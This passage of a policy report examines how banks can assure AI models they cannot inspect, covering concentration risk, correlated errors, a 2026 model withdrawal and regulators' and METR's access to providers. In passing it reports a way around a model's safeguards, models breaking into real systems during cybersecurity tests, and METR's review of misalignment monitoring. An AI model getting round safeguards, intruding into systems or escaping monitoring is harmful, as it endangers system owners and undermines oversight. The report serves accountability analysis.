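Few deployers could use the weights if they had them. Agarwal and colleagues ran their small models on a single Nvidia chip, but a leading provider's model needs far more hardware. Deployers would also need staff who know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of interpretability tools too long and noisy for their AI investigator, and had to filter it in several stages. Cywiński and colleagues used models for which others had already built the tools. A community bank has nobody to do this work, and it would also have to protect its copy of a valuable model.

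The bank could ask the software company to use a model with published weights, and could then hire someone to examine it. But developers of such models often do not publish the full training data. Meta, for example, does not publish it for its Llama models, although the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models.

Outcome evidence may still be enough for many uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses the advantage that a black-box test does not depend on how the system works inside. Agarwal and colleagues had the weights of all four models but never needed them to find the gaps in refusals. This argument is strongest where the task is narrow, the inputs change slowly and people can correct mistakes. Sorting complaints fits that description fairly well. The bank can test the software on its own messages, keep sampling those the software did not flag, and answer a missed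 complaint late, with an apology and compensation, so examining the weights would add little.

The argument is weaker for loan refusals, because the law requires the real reasons for each applicant's refusal, and good average performance doesn't reveal them. It is also weak where a single failure could do severe harm. Interpretability can't yet supply those reasons or rule out such a failure, so a lender does better to choose a decision method whose reasons it can read directly.

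A bank with some bargaining power would probably learn more from development records and the provider's internal test results than from the weights. Its existing staff could read those documents to find out what the developers trained the model on, which weaknesses they already know about and which cases they never tried.

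## What happens when many firms depend on the same few models?

Hundreds of banks may run complaints software, chatbots and loan tools on the same model. This creates risks that a bank cannot measure by testing its own product. Supervisors tend to call all of these concentration risk, but the risks have different causes and remedies.

Lock-in affects one bank at a time, for example when its provider raises prices or withdraws a model and the bank needs six months to switch. A common outage hits many banks at once because they rely on the same model or the cloud that runs it, and it is easy to notice. With correlated error, many banks make the same mistake about the same people while every system runs normally. If complaints software misses letters from executors at one bank, it probably misses them at every bank that uses the same model, but each bank sees only a few odd cases.

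### How concentrated the supply is

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 firms on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and compute relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England put the share of the top three providers at 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The regulators warn against comparing the two surveys closely, because the respondents and scope changed.

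Dependence on third parties has grown fastest in the AI systems that firms rate highly material. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third parties supplied 53% of these systems this year, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for the systems they built themselves. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents now, and 63% expect them to be one in one to three years.

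A Cambridge Judge Business School survey found that 76% of financial firms worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026 (Seers 2026, *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*), so the shares have probably changed since. They add up to 183%, so many firms already use more than one provider. But a firm that writes code with one model and answers customers with another depends on both and has no backup for either. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms.

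These figures count every relationship equally, whether it supports a pilot project or a bank's whole complaints operation. They probably also miss some dependence on models, because a bank that buys finished software may report the vendor but not the model behind it. The Financial Stability Board (2025) devoted a case study to financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, and its report lists third-party dependencies among the vulnerabilities that are hardest to monitor, because of a lack of data and transparency.

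Members of a consortium that the British authorities run with industry think the tightest bottlenecks are in models and computing, where firms have few alternatives. Their view rests partly on a survey of their own professional network and is not Bank of England policy, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

### Three lenders and one applicant

Suppose three lenders serve a town, and each wrongly refuses 2% of the applicants who should get a loan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse a good applicant is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million, so almost everyone whom one lender wrongly refuses can get a loan from another. If all three use one model that gives each applicant the same answer everywhere, the chance is 2%, or 20,000 in a million, and applying to another lender doesn't help.

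Each lender's own error rate is 2% in both cases, so a validator at any of the three would get the same result from her outcomes analysis and see nothing wrong. The consortium's members said that an outage could spread between firms within minutes, while correlated errors build up gradually and may become apparent only when someone compares firms.

Real lenders fall between the two extremes. They write their own prompts, set their own cut-offs and hold different information about an applicant, so two lenders that rent the same model will sometimes disagree. But if a model overrates one type of borrower, every lender that relies on it will approve too many of those borrowers, and they may all default in the same recession.

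### Why firms would choose the same model anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that leaves all of them worse off. In their model, two employers rank the same candidates. Each can use its own staff, who make independent mistakes, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. One employer, picked at random, hires first, and the other chooses from those who remain.

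A small example shows how this works. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. Every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The average value of the person an employer hires is:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
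|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each of the two employers gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 6.18 each, when they would have got 6.21 each if both had relied on their own staff. The algorithm's advantage comes from its accuracy, but when both employers use it, no one else can notice a good candidate it overlooks.

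The loss in this example is tiny, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the staff. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both employers would do better by sharing it. The example therefore shows that firms acting sensibly in their own interest can't be relied on to preserve variety, since nobody rewards them for it, but not that a shared model is usually bad for firms. Supervisors also seem to worry about concentration more than firms do, as one would expect if others bear part of the harm. In the Cambridge survey, 43% of regulators were concerned about it, compared with 28% of the industry.

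### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so firms may reduce their shared risk less than expected by using different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked their wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match only a third of the time.

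Models with the same architecture or from the same provider had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Firms that each buy the best model available may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the number of suppliers. The paper also simulated a hiring market and found effects consistent with the theory of monoculture.

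Suppose the three lenders use different models, but the second refuses half of the good applicants whom the first refuses, and the third refuses 70% of those whom both refuse. Then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.7 of good applicants, or 7,000 in a million, get no loan anywhere. That is fewer than the 20,000 with a shared model, but almost 900 times the figure for independent lenders. These percentages are invented, and exam-style questions are a poor guide to loan applications. To measure the real overlap, lenders would have to run a common set of old applications through each of their systems and count the people whom all of them wrongly refuse.

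### The withdrawal of June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and that Anthropic saw no choice but to disable both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site on international affairs. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and said that other companies' models could be made to do similar things.

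All customers of the two models lost access. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of users. Mythos 5 was a restricted model that Anthropic had opened to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many of those with access were using it to look for weaknesses in software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration. Over the weekend, more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban because it took the best tools away from defenders.

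Customers who needed a model that night could use Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, or go to a competitor. It is unclear how many did either. Neither Kahn nor Bloomberg Government names a bank that had to stop serving its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of the people using their AI, a difficult question for a bank with staff in many countries.

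The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and access was due to return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

If the complaints software had run on Fable 5, the bank would have received about 49,000 messages in those 18 days, including nearly 1,500 legal complaints. The software company could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening, but unless someone had already tested it on the bank's labelled messages, nobody would have known how many complaints it missed. A contract with a transition period would not have helped, because the law forbade the provider to keep supplying Fable 5.

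The episode was a mild test of the financial system. It involved one provider, lasted less than three weeks and left the older models running, and few banks are likely to have moved regulated work onto the new models it affected. A repeat could be worse. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research organisation, who expects officials to see future models from OpenAI and Google as potential security risks too. A bank that kept OpenAI as its backup for Anthropic would have been safe in June, but it would not be safe from an order that covered both companies.

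Firms can also lose access to a model in one place and keep it in others. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models because they read Anthropic's terms of use strictly. The banks made the decision themselves, and the models kept working elsewhere.

### What ties a deployer to one model

Much of what makes a firm's product work is specific to the model it rents, so switching to another model is harder in practice than changing a line in its software.

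The software company has spent months rewriting its prompts until one model correctly flagged angry, vague and misspelt complaints. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts. If the software sends a case to a person whenever the model's probability is below 80%, that cut-off won't carry over to a model with different probabilities, or to an API that returns none. The company can take its training examples to another provider, but not its fine-tuned model.

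The connections to other systems need work too. Models differ in how they request a customer's account record or a search of past letters, and in what they do when the request fails. If the product searches old letters using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, the embeddings from one company's model don't work with another's, so the software company has to process the whole archive again.

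When the bank switches models, the main thing it can keep is its test set. It can reuse its labelled messages, but the old results do not apply to the new model, so it has to run the whole validation again. Staff also have to learn a new pattern of mistakes. If they know that the current model confuses complaints with refund requests, they look out for it, but that habit does not help with a model that fails on long letters.

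An exit plan sets out how a firm would replace a model if it had to. For the complaints software, a useful plan would name the replacement, record its latest score on the labelled messages, and set out who would approve the switch, how quickly, and what staff would do in the meantime. If the bank writes only that it "would move to an alternative provider", it leaves all this work until it has to switch, when it has the least time to do it.

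### What a second supplier costs, and what it protects against

Suppose the software company pays $40,000 a year for its model and decides to keep a second one ready. An engineer needs two weeks to adapt the prompts and connections, and a validator needs two weeks to check the results. At $4,000 a week each, their work costs $16,000, and running 100,000 old messages as a test adds about $4,000. If the two models change a total of three times a year and the work has to be redone each time, the annual bill is $60,000, or 1.5 times what the company pays for the model it uses.

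A vendor with twenty bank customers could spread that cost at $3,000 each, although each bank would still have to check the second model on its own messages. Banks therefore have good reason to ask their vendors for a tested fallback before building one themselves. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy*, the consultancy's response to the June order, calls reliance on a single model a "fatal liability" and recommends that firms pay for minimum backup options. That is too strong for complaints software, since three people can sort the messages by hand. It fits better for a system that checks payments for fraud in real time, which no number of staff could replace overnight.

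How much protection a fallback gives depends on what has gone wrong:

| Fallback | The provider has an outage | A government bans one model | The model makes systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | May fail too | Available, as in June 2026 | Probably makes many of the same ones |
| Same model on another cloud | Usually works | Unavailable | Makes the same ones |
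| Another provider's model | Works, unless both use one cloud | Works, unless the ban covers both | Makes some of the same ones |
| Published weights on the bank's own computers | Works | Works | Makes some of the same ones |
| Staff | Works | Works | Make different ones |

A second supplier gives a firm much less protection against outages when both suppliers can fail from the same cause. Suppose each of two suppliers is down for 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each supplier's outages come from a cloud company that both use, both are down at once for nearly nine hours a year.

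A similar problem arises if the bank uses the second model as a check and counts a message as a complaint when either model flags it. If each model misses 1% of complaints independently, both miss 3 of the year's 30,000. If the second model misses half of the complaints that the first one misses, both miss 150. The check still halves the number of missed complaints, from 300 to 150, which may be worth the money. But a bank that assumed independence would underestimate the complaints missed by both models by a factor of fifty.

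Models with published weights best protect a bank against withdrawal, because nobody else can switch off a copy on the bank's own computers. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the Financial Stability Board's 2025 report says these models may reduce some of the concentration, but warns that models which reason at length can cost more to run.

On 25 November 2026 the British technology trade association techUK launched a paper on supplier choice in finance. Its page on the launch, *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), covers how firms can keep serving customers if a supplier changes its terms, retires a model or suffers an outage. The paper argues that firms do not need to own the technology if they have the capability, control and choice to manage it at a proportionate cost. One panel at the launch discussed what would help firms use the choice they already have, including evidence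 that a firm can take with it and a fair sharing of costs.

Suppliers have an interest in that answer, since techUK represents technology companies and the database company MariaDB sponsored the launch. But the point about evidence is sound. Most of the $60,000 in the example pays for people to adapt the product and prove that it works, so making that proof reusable would make choice cheaper. Control is harder to establish. A bank that has a second model on paper but has never run a day's messages through it does not have much choice.

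### Assessing concentration under DORA

Article 29 of DORA, an EU law, requires a financial firm to examine its dependence on suppliers before it signs a contract for technology services that support a critical or important function. The firm must consider whether the contract would tie it to a supplier it cannot easily replace, or would add to several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

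If the supplier may subcontract, the firm must also weigh the risks of subcontracting, especially to a company outside the EU, and assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would limit its ability to monitor the work. If the supplier is outside the EU, the firm must consider whether the law can be enforced there. The June order shows that enforcement of foreign law may also be a risk.

The article sets no limit on concentration. A bank can conclude that the best model comes from a supplier it already uses for four other services, record its reasons and sign the contract. Article 28 also requires exit strategies for critical functions. Firms must document, sufficiently test and review these strategies, and identify alternatives in advance.

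It also looks at only one firm at a time, and it may miss some of the concentration even there. If the bank buys its complaints software, loan tool and chatbot from three unrelated vendors that all rent the same model, it has three suppliers that are not obviously "closely connected". The bank would find the shared dependence only by checking which companies its vendors rely on, and the best place to check is the register of subcontractors that DORA requires. Supervisors who collect these registers can see how many banks depend on the same model provider, at least for critical functions, but not whether those banks are refusing the same applicants.

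Outside the EU, most of this is a matter of good practice. The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices of 2026 cover supply-chain concentration and business continuity, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), which was describing the consultation draft. Britain's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, published in July 2026, calls for more diverse supply and more domestic capability but avoids protectionism, according to the law firm CMS.

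### Are a few large suppliers safer?

There are reasonable arguments for concentration. A large provider can afford security teams, spare data centres and extensive testing that small ones could not. When something breaks, thousands of customers complain within days, and one repair reaches all of them. A supervisor with twenty specialists can also learn far more about four companies than about four hundred, provided that it has powers over them. Some authorities get these powers by designating suppliers as critical.

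The drawback is that failures are larger when they happen. Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, has warned that one failure at a provider that serves thousands of firms can spread across the financial system, Wraight reports. Large providers have problems too, as Anthropic's three overlapping faults in 2025 showed. Having only a few suppliers also makes it easy for a government to cut off access. The June order made two leading models unavailable worldwide with a single letter.

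A more accurate shared model can make fewer mistakes overall and still leave more people without a loan. Suppose three lenders can either share one model that wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants, or each use a different model that wrongly refuses 4%, with errors independent of the others'. If a million good applicants each apply to all three lenders, the shared model produces 60,000 wrong refusals and leaves 20,000 people with no loan. The separate models produce 120,000 wrong refusals but leave only about 64 people with no loan.

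Whether it is better for firms to use different models or share the most accurate one depends on whether people can go elsewhere. A borrower or job applicant rejected by one firm can try another, but this gives her a second chance only if the firms use different models, so lenders and employers have the strongest reason to avoid converging on one. A customer with a complaint can only send it to her own bank. If the bank's software misses it, she isn't helped if another bank's software would have caught it, so she is better off with the more accurate model even if every bank uses the same one.

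## Can a regulator or outside evaluator inspect the provider instead?

If hundreds of banks rent the same model, one inspector with real access to its provider could examine it for all of them, which would save a lot of work. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into a review of Anthropic for eleven weeks this autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). More than 4,000 American banking organisations have to manage third-party risk, by the Consumer Bankers Association's count. If each did a review of that size, they would need more than 2,000 people working for a year, and Anthropic would have to host every review.

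Many banks could not inspect the provider themselves. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit even their own IT provider.

An inspector could also see things that customers can't find by testing. For the complaints software, these would include the model provider's internal test results by language, its log of changes to the servers behind a pinned version, and its list of known weaknesses.

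### What US bank supervisors can examine

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank supervisors examine companies that do certain work for banks, as if the banks were doing that work on their own premises. The OCC reminded suppliers of this power in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement*. The technology suppliers that bank supervisors cover include core application processors and electronic funds transfer switches, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

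The Act covers jobs such as sorting checks, calculating interest and preparing notices, as well as "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Sorting a bank's letters is clerical work, so the Act probably covers the complaints software company. It is less likely to cover the model provider. The Act applies to services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", and an agency could argue that "otherwise" includes services from a company with which the bank has no contract. The provider would reply that it rents a general-purpose model to a software company and does no work for the bank.

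The Consumer Bankers Association and its partner groups discuss the Act in their May report as something for the agencies to study, and do not recommend relying on it yet. They list several obstacles:

- The agencies have too few examiners.
- It is unclear which vendors the Act covers.
- Examining a large technology company with methods designed for banks would be complicated.
- It is an open question whether an agency can send a formal demand for corrections directly to a company that is not a bank.

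The groups still see most of these as questions of priority, because the agencies would have to examine only a few cloud companies and model developers.

They also think the Act could work without any examinations. If the agencies announced that they were prepared to examine vendors that repeatedly refuse banks' reasonable requests, vendors would have a reason to cooperate. The announcement would cost almost nothing, but it would work only if vendors believed it. Model providers have some reason to doubt it, because the agencies have dropped generative AI from their model guidance and proposed shorter guidance on third parties.

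Campbell reported that the agencies' September 2026 statement on core service providers, together with the proposed third-party guidance, would increase supervisory oversight of the companies that run banks' account systems. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) describes the underlying problem as dependency. A small bank has few alternatives, and the fees for moving its accounts to another system can make an exit plan worthless.

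The statement is not about foundation models, but many small banks get their AI through a core provider. Examiners could ask that provider which model its complaints tool uses and how often the tool misses a complaint. They would learn little about the model itself, because the core provider usually rents it from another company.

Credit unions have less protection than banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (May 2025) that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has no authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers. The GAO had asked Congress to consider granting that authority in 2015, and it repeated the request in the report. If a bank and a credit union buy the same complaints software, the bank's supervisor can examine the software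 company, while the credit union's supervisor can only ask the credit union about it. The NCUA has joined the new guidance proposal, but guidance cannot give it authority that Congress has not granted.

### Critical suppliers in Europe, and insurers' vendors

DORA gives the EU's three financial supervisory authorities direct power over technology suppliers that they designate as critical. They consider how much harm a large failure would do, how many important firms rely on the supplier, and how easily those firms could replace it. One authority leads the oversight and can demand documents, interview staff, enter premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort,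 order financial firms to stop using it.

The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google comes closest to being a model provider under this regime, because it develops its own models and sells them through its cloud service. The law directs overseers to examine the security, availability, continuity and "quality" of services. An overseer could read "quality" to include how often a model gets things wrong, but the other criteria concern keeping systems running.

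Britain has had a similar regime in force since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and give it orders. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to start with critical AI and cloud providers. This test may suit an outage at a model provider better than the correlated errors described earlier, since no service is disrupted when every lender refuses the same good applicants.

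American insurance regulators, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, have drafted a framework for companies that supply insurers with data or models, but it is not yet in force. It would concentrate on pricing and underwriting, and would require these companies to register with the states, govern their products properly and answer regulators' questions. Colorado lets vendors send documents directly to the regulator but does not require it, so the framework would remove the need for the vendor's agreement there. It would fit a company that sells a finished underwriting model, but might not cover a foundation-model provider whose model is one component of that product.

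### The powers of AI regulators

The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest legal access to foundation models. Under the EU AI Act, it can request documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

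A bank's missed complaints would not justify an evaluation under either heading. But under Article 75 of the Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk system, such as a tool that rates loan applicants, can ask the AI Office for help if it cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model. The AI Office can compel the provider to hand the information over and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. For banks' own high-risk systems, the national authority is normally the financial supervisor, so an EU bank supervisor could get information, through the AI Office, from a model provider with which neither it nor the bank has any relationship. This procedure will have little use until the high-risk rules for credit take effect in December 2027, and it does not cover complaints software.

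In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, partly because of the export order that took two Anthropic models off the market that month. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. A bank therefore cannot find out what the government tested or conclude anything from a model's release.

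The regimes also differ in who learns what the inspectors find:

| Regime | Model providers covered | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | Unsettled | Supervisors; banks that are already customers can get a report |
| EU critical suppliers (DORA) | Cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Supervisors, who tell financial firms about the risks |
| UK critical third parties | None as of January 2026 | Regulators; the supplier must give customers some information |
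| US insurers' vendors | None yet | State regulators, under the plan |
| EU AI Office | All that offer models in the EU | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| US pre-release access | Developers that take part | The government |

The American rule on examination reports is least helpful to a bank that is still choosing a supplier. The Independent Community Bankers of America has asked the OCC for better access to supervisory information about providers and for shared checks on them, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*.

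### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have got further inside some model providers than any financial regulator is known to have done, but with the providers' consent. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

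METR published two main pieces of work on the company this autumn. The first, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They compare as follows:

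| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is catastrophic harm from misaligned models unlikely? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | About fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
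| Conclusion | The risk was probably low | Models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |

METR held neither conclusion firmly. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

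In the November assessment, the estimate on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

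Even so, the access revealed information outsiders could not have known. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

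Preparing for an inspection can also expose a problem. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While assembling records to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched some 481 million records and found no others as serious.

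### Would an inspection answer a bank's question?

None of these inspections would have measured how often the complaints software misses a complaint. METR studied whether models might cause a catastrophe and how fast they are improving. The AI Office looks for systemic risks and breaches of the AI Act, and the financial regimes mostly concern services that fail or leak data. A model could do well in all of these inspections and still miss a fifth of the complaints written in Spanish.

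An inspector could also ask about ordinary errors, however. Many of the facts a bank lacks are the same for every customer, so an inspector could establish them once. These include whether the provider tests new versions in Spanish, how much worse a version must get on some task before the provider delays its release, and whether a pinned version has stayed fixed. The inspector could also read the training records. An experienced bank examiner could do this work without interpreting a model's activations, which has not proved reliable even for researchers who have the weights.

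But the result for a bank also depends on the software company's prompts and filters, and on how the bank's customers write. An inspector at the provider sees none of these, so the bank has to run its own test even if the inspection was thorough.

An inspection also goes out of date. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, by which time a software company could have moved to a newer model. Continuous access should shorten the delay, which is one of the better arguments for placing evaluators inside a provider rather than sending them in once a year.

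### Consent, independence and secrecy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

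The point about authority is correct, and no promise from Anthropic can fully answer it. The point about independence is harder to settle. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and some of its published findings were unflattering to Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also made a general pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not law.

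A law could force a provider to admit inspectors, but the inspectors would still need methods for assessing its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because companies do not make standard claims that someone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can issue SOC 2 reports because their profession agreed on the criteria first. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. This objection is weaker for ordinary errors, because researchers know how to measure a miss rate. A bank supervisor inspecting a model provider would therefore face fewer unsolved problems than METR does.

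Secrecy remains a problem in both cases. METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that most of the best evidence for the November estimate is missing. That is more than an ordinary confidential report would tell them, but a validator at a bank still can't check the reasoning.

Evaluators could instead give the full evidence to a regulator and publish a shorter version. Bank examiners already handle confidential material, and a provider worried about competitors has less reason to worry about a supervisor bound to secrecy. The drawback is that everyone else would have to trust two institutions instead of one.

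### What people do with a pass

A favourable report on a provider could make its customers less careful. Suppose the bank plans to test the complaints software on 3,000 labelled complaints, then reads a favourable review and tests it on only 300, even though the reviewer may never have tested the model on a complaint. If the software flags every complaint in the smaller test, the bank can rule out only miss rates above 1%, whereas the same result on 3,000 complaints would rule out rates above 0.1%. The software could therefore miss as many as 300 complaints a year without the bank knowing, instead of 30.

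Caveats also tend to disappear as a finding spreads. AP (2026) summed up METR's November estimate by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the limitation to well-specified tasks. A bank's purchasing department would probably read a summary like this rather than the assessment.

One remedy is to state on the certificate what it does not cover. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), which proposes a certification body like the one the FDIC has discussed with trade groups, describes certification as a "green light to consider" a supplier. The bank would still have to judge whether the product suits its purpose, whether the contract is adequate and how customers would be affected. Certification would leave a community bank more time for these questions, which only the bank can answer.

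The bank also stays responsible for work it outsources, so if the software misses a complaint, the bank cannot defend itself to the customer or its examiner by citing a clean inspection of the model provider.

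## How can a deployer limit harm from a model it cannot inspect?

Even after the bank tests the complaints software, bargains with its vendor and reads what regulators publish about the model provider, it won't know how the model will treat a kind of message nobody has tried. Engineers in nuclear power and medical devices have worked with similar components for decades. Their regulators accept parts whose manufacture the buyer did not control, provided the buyer verifies the properties that matter for the job and limits the harm if the part fails.

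### Ordinary parts in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants normally buy safety-related parts from suppliers with a special quality programme for designing, making and testing each part. Many suppliers gave up these programmes, and plants turned to ordinary commercial products. These were often cheaper and well proven, but their makers had kept fewer records than nuclear rules require, as explained in *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

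"Commercial-grade dedication" is the process by which a plant shows that an ordinary part will do its safety job as reliably as a specially made one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it for its inspectors in the NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*. For a circuit breaker, it would go like this:

1. State what the part must do for safety, and in what conditions. The breaker must cut the power to a pump, even during an earthquake.
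2. Work out how it could fail. It could stick, open too slowly, or open when it shouldn't.
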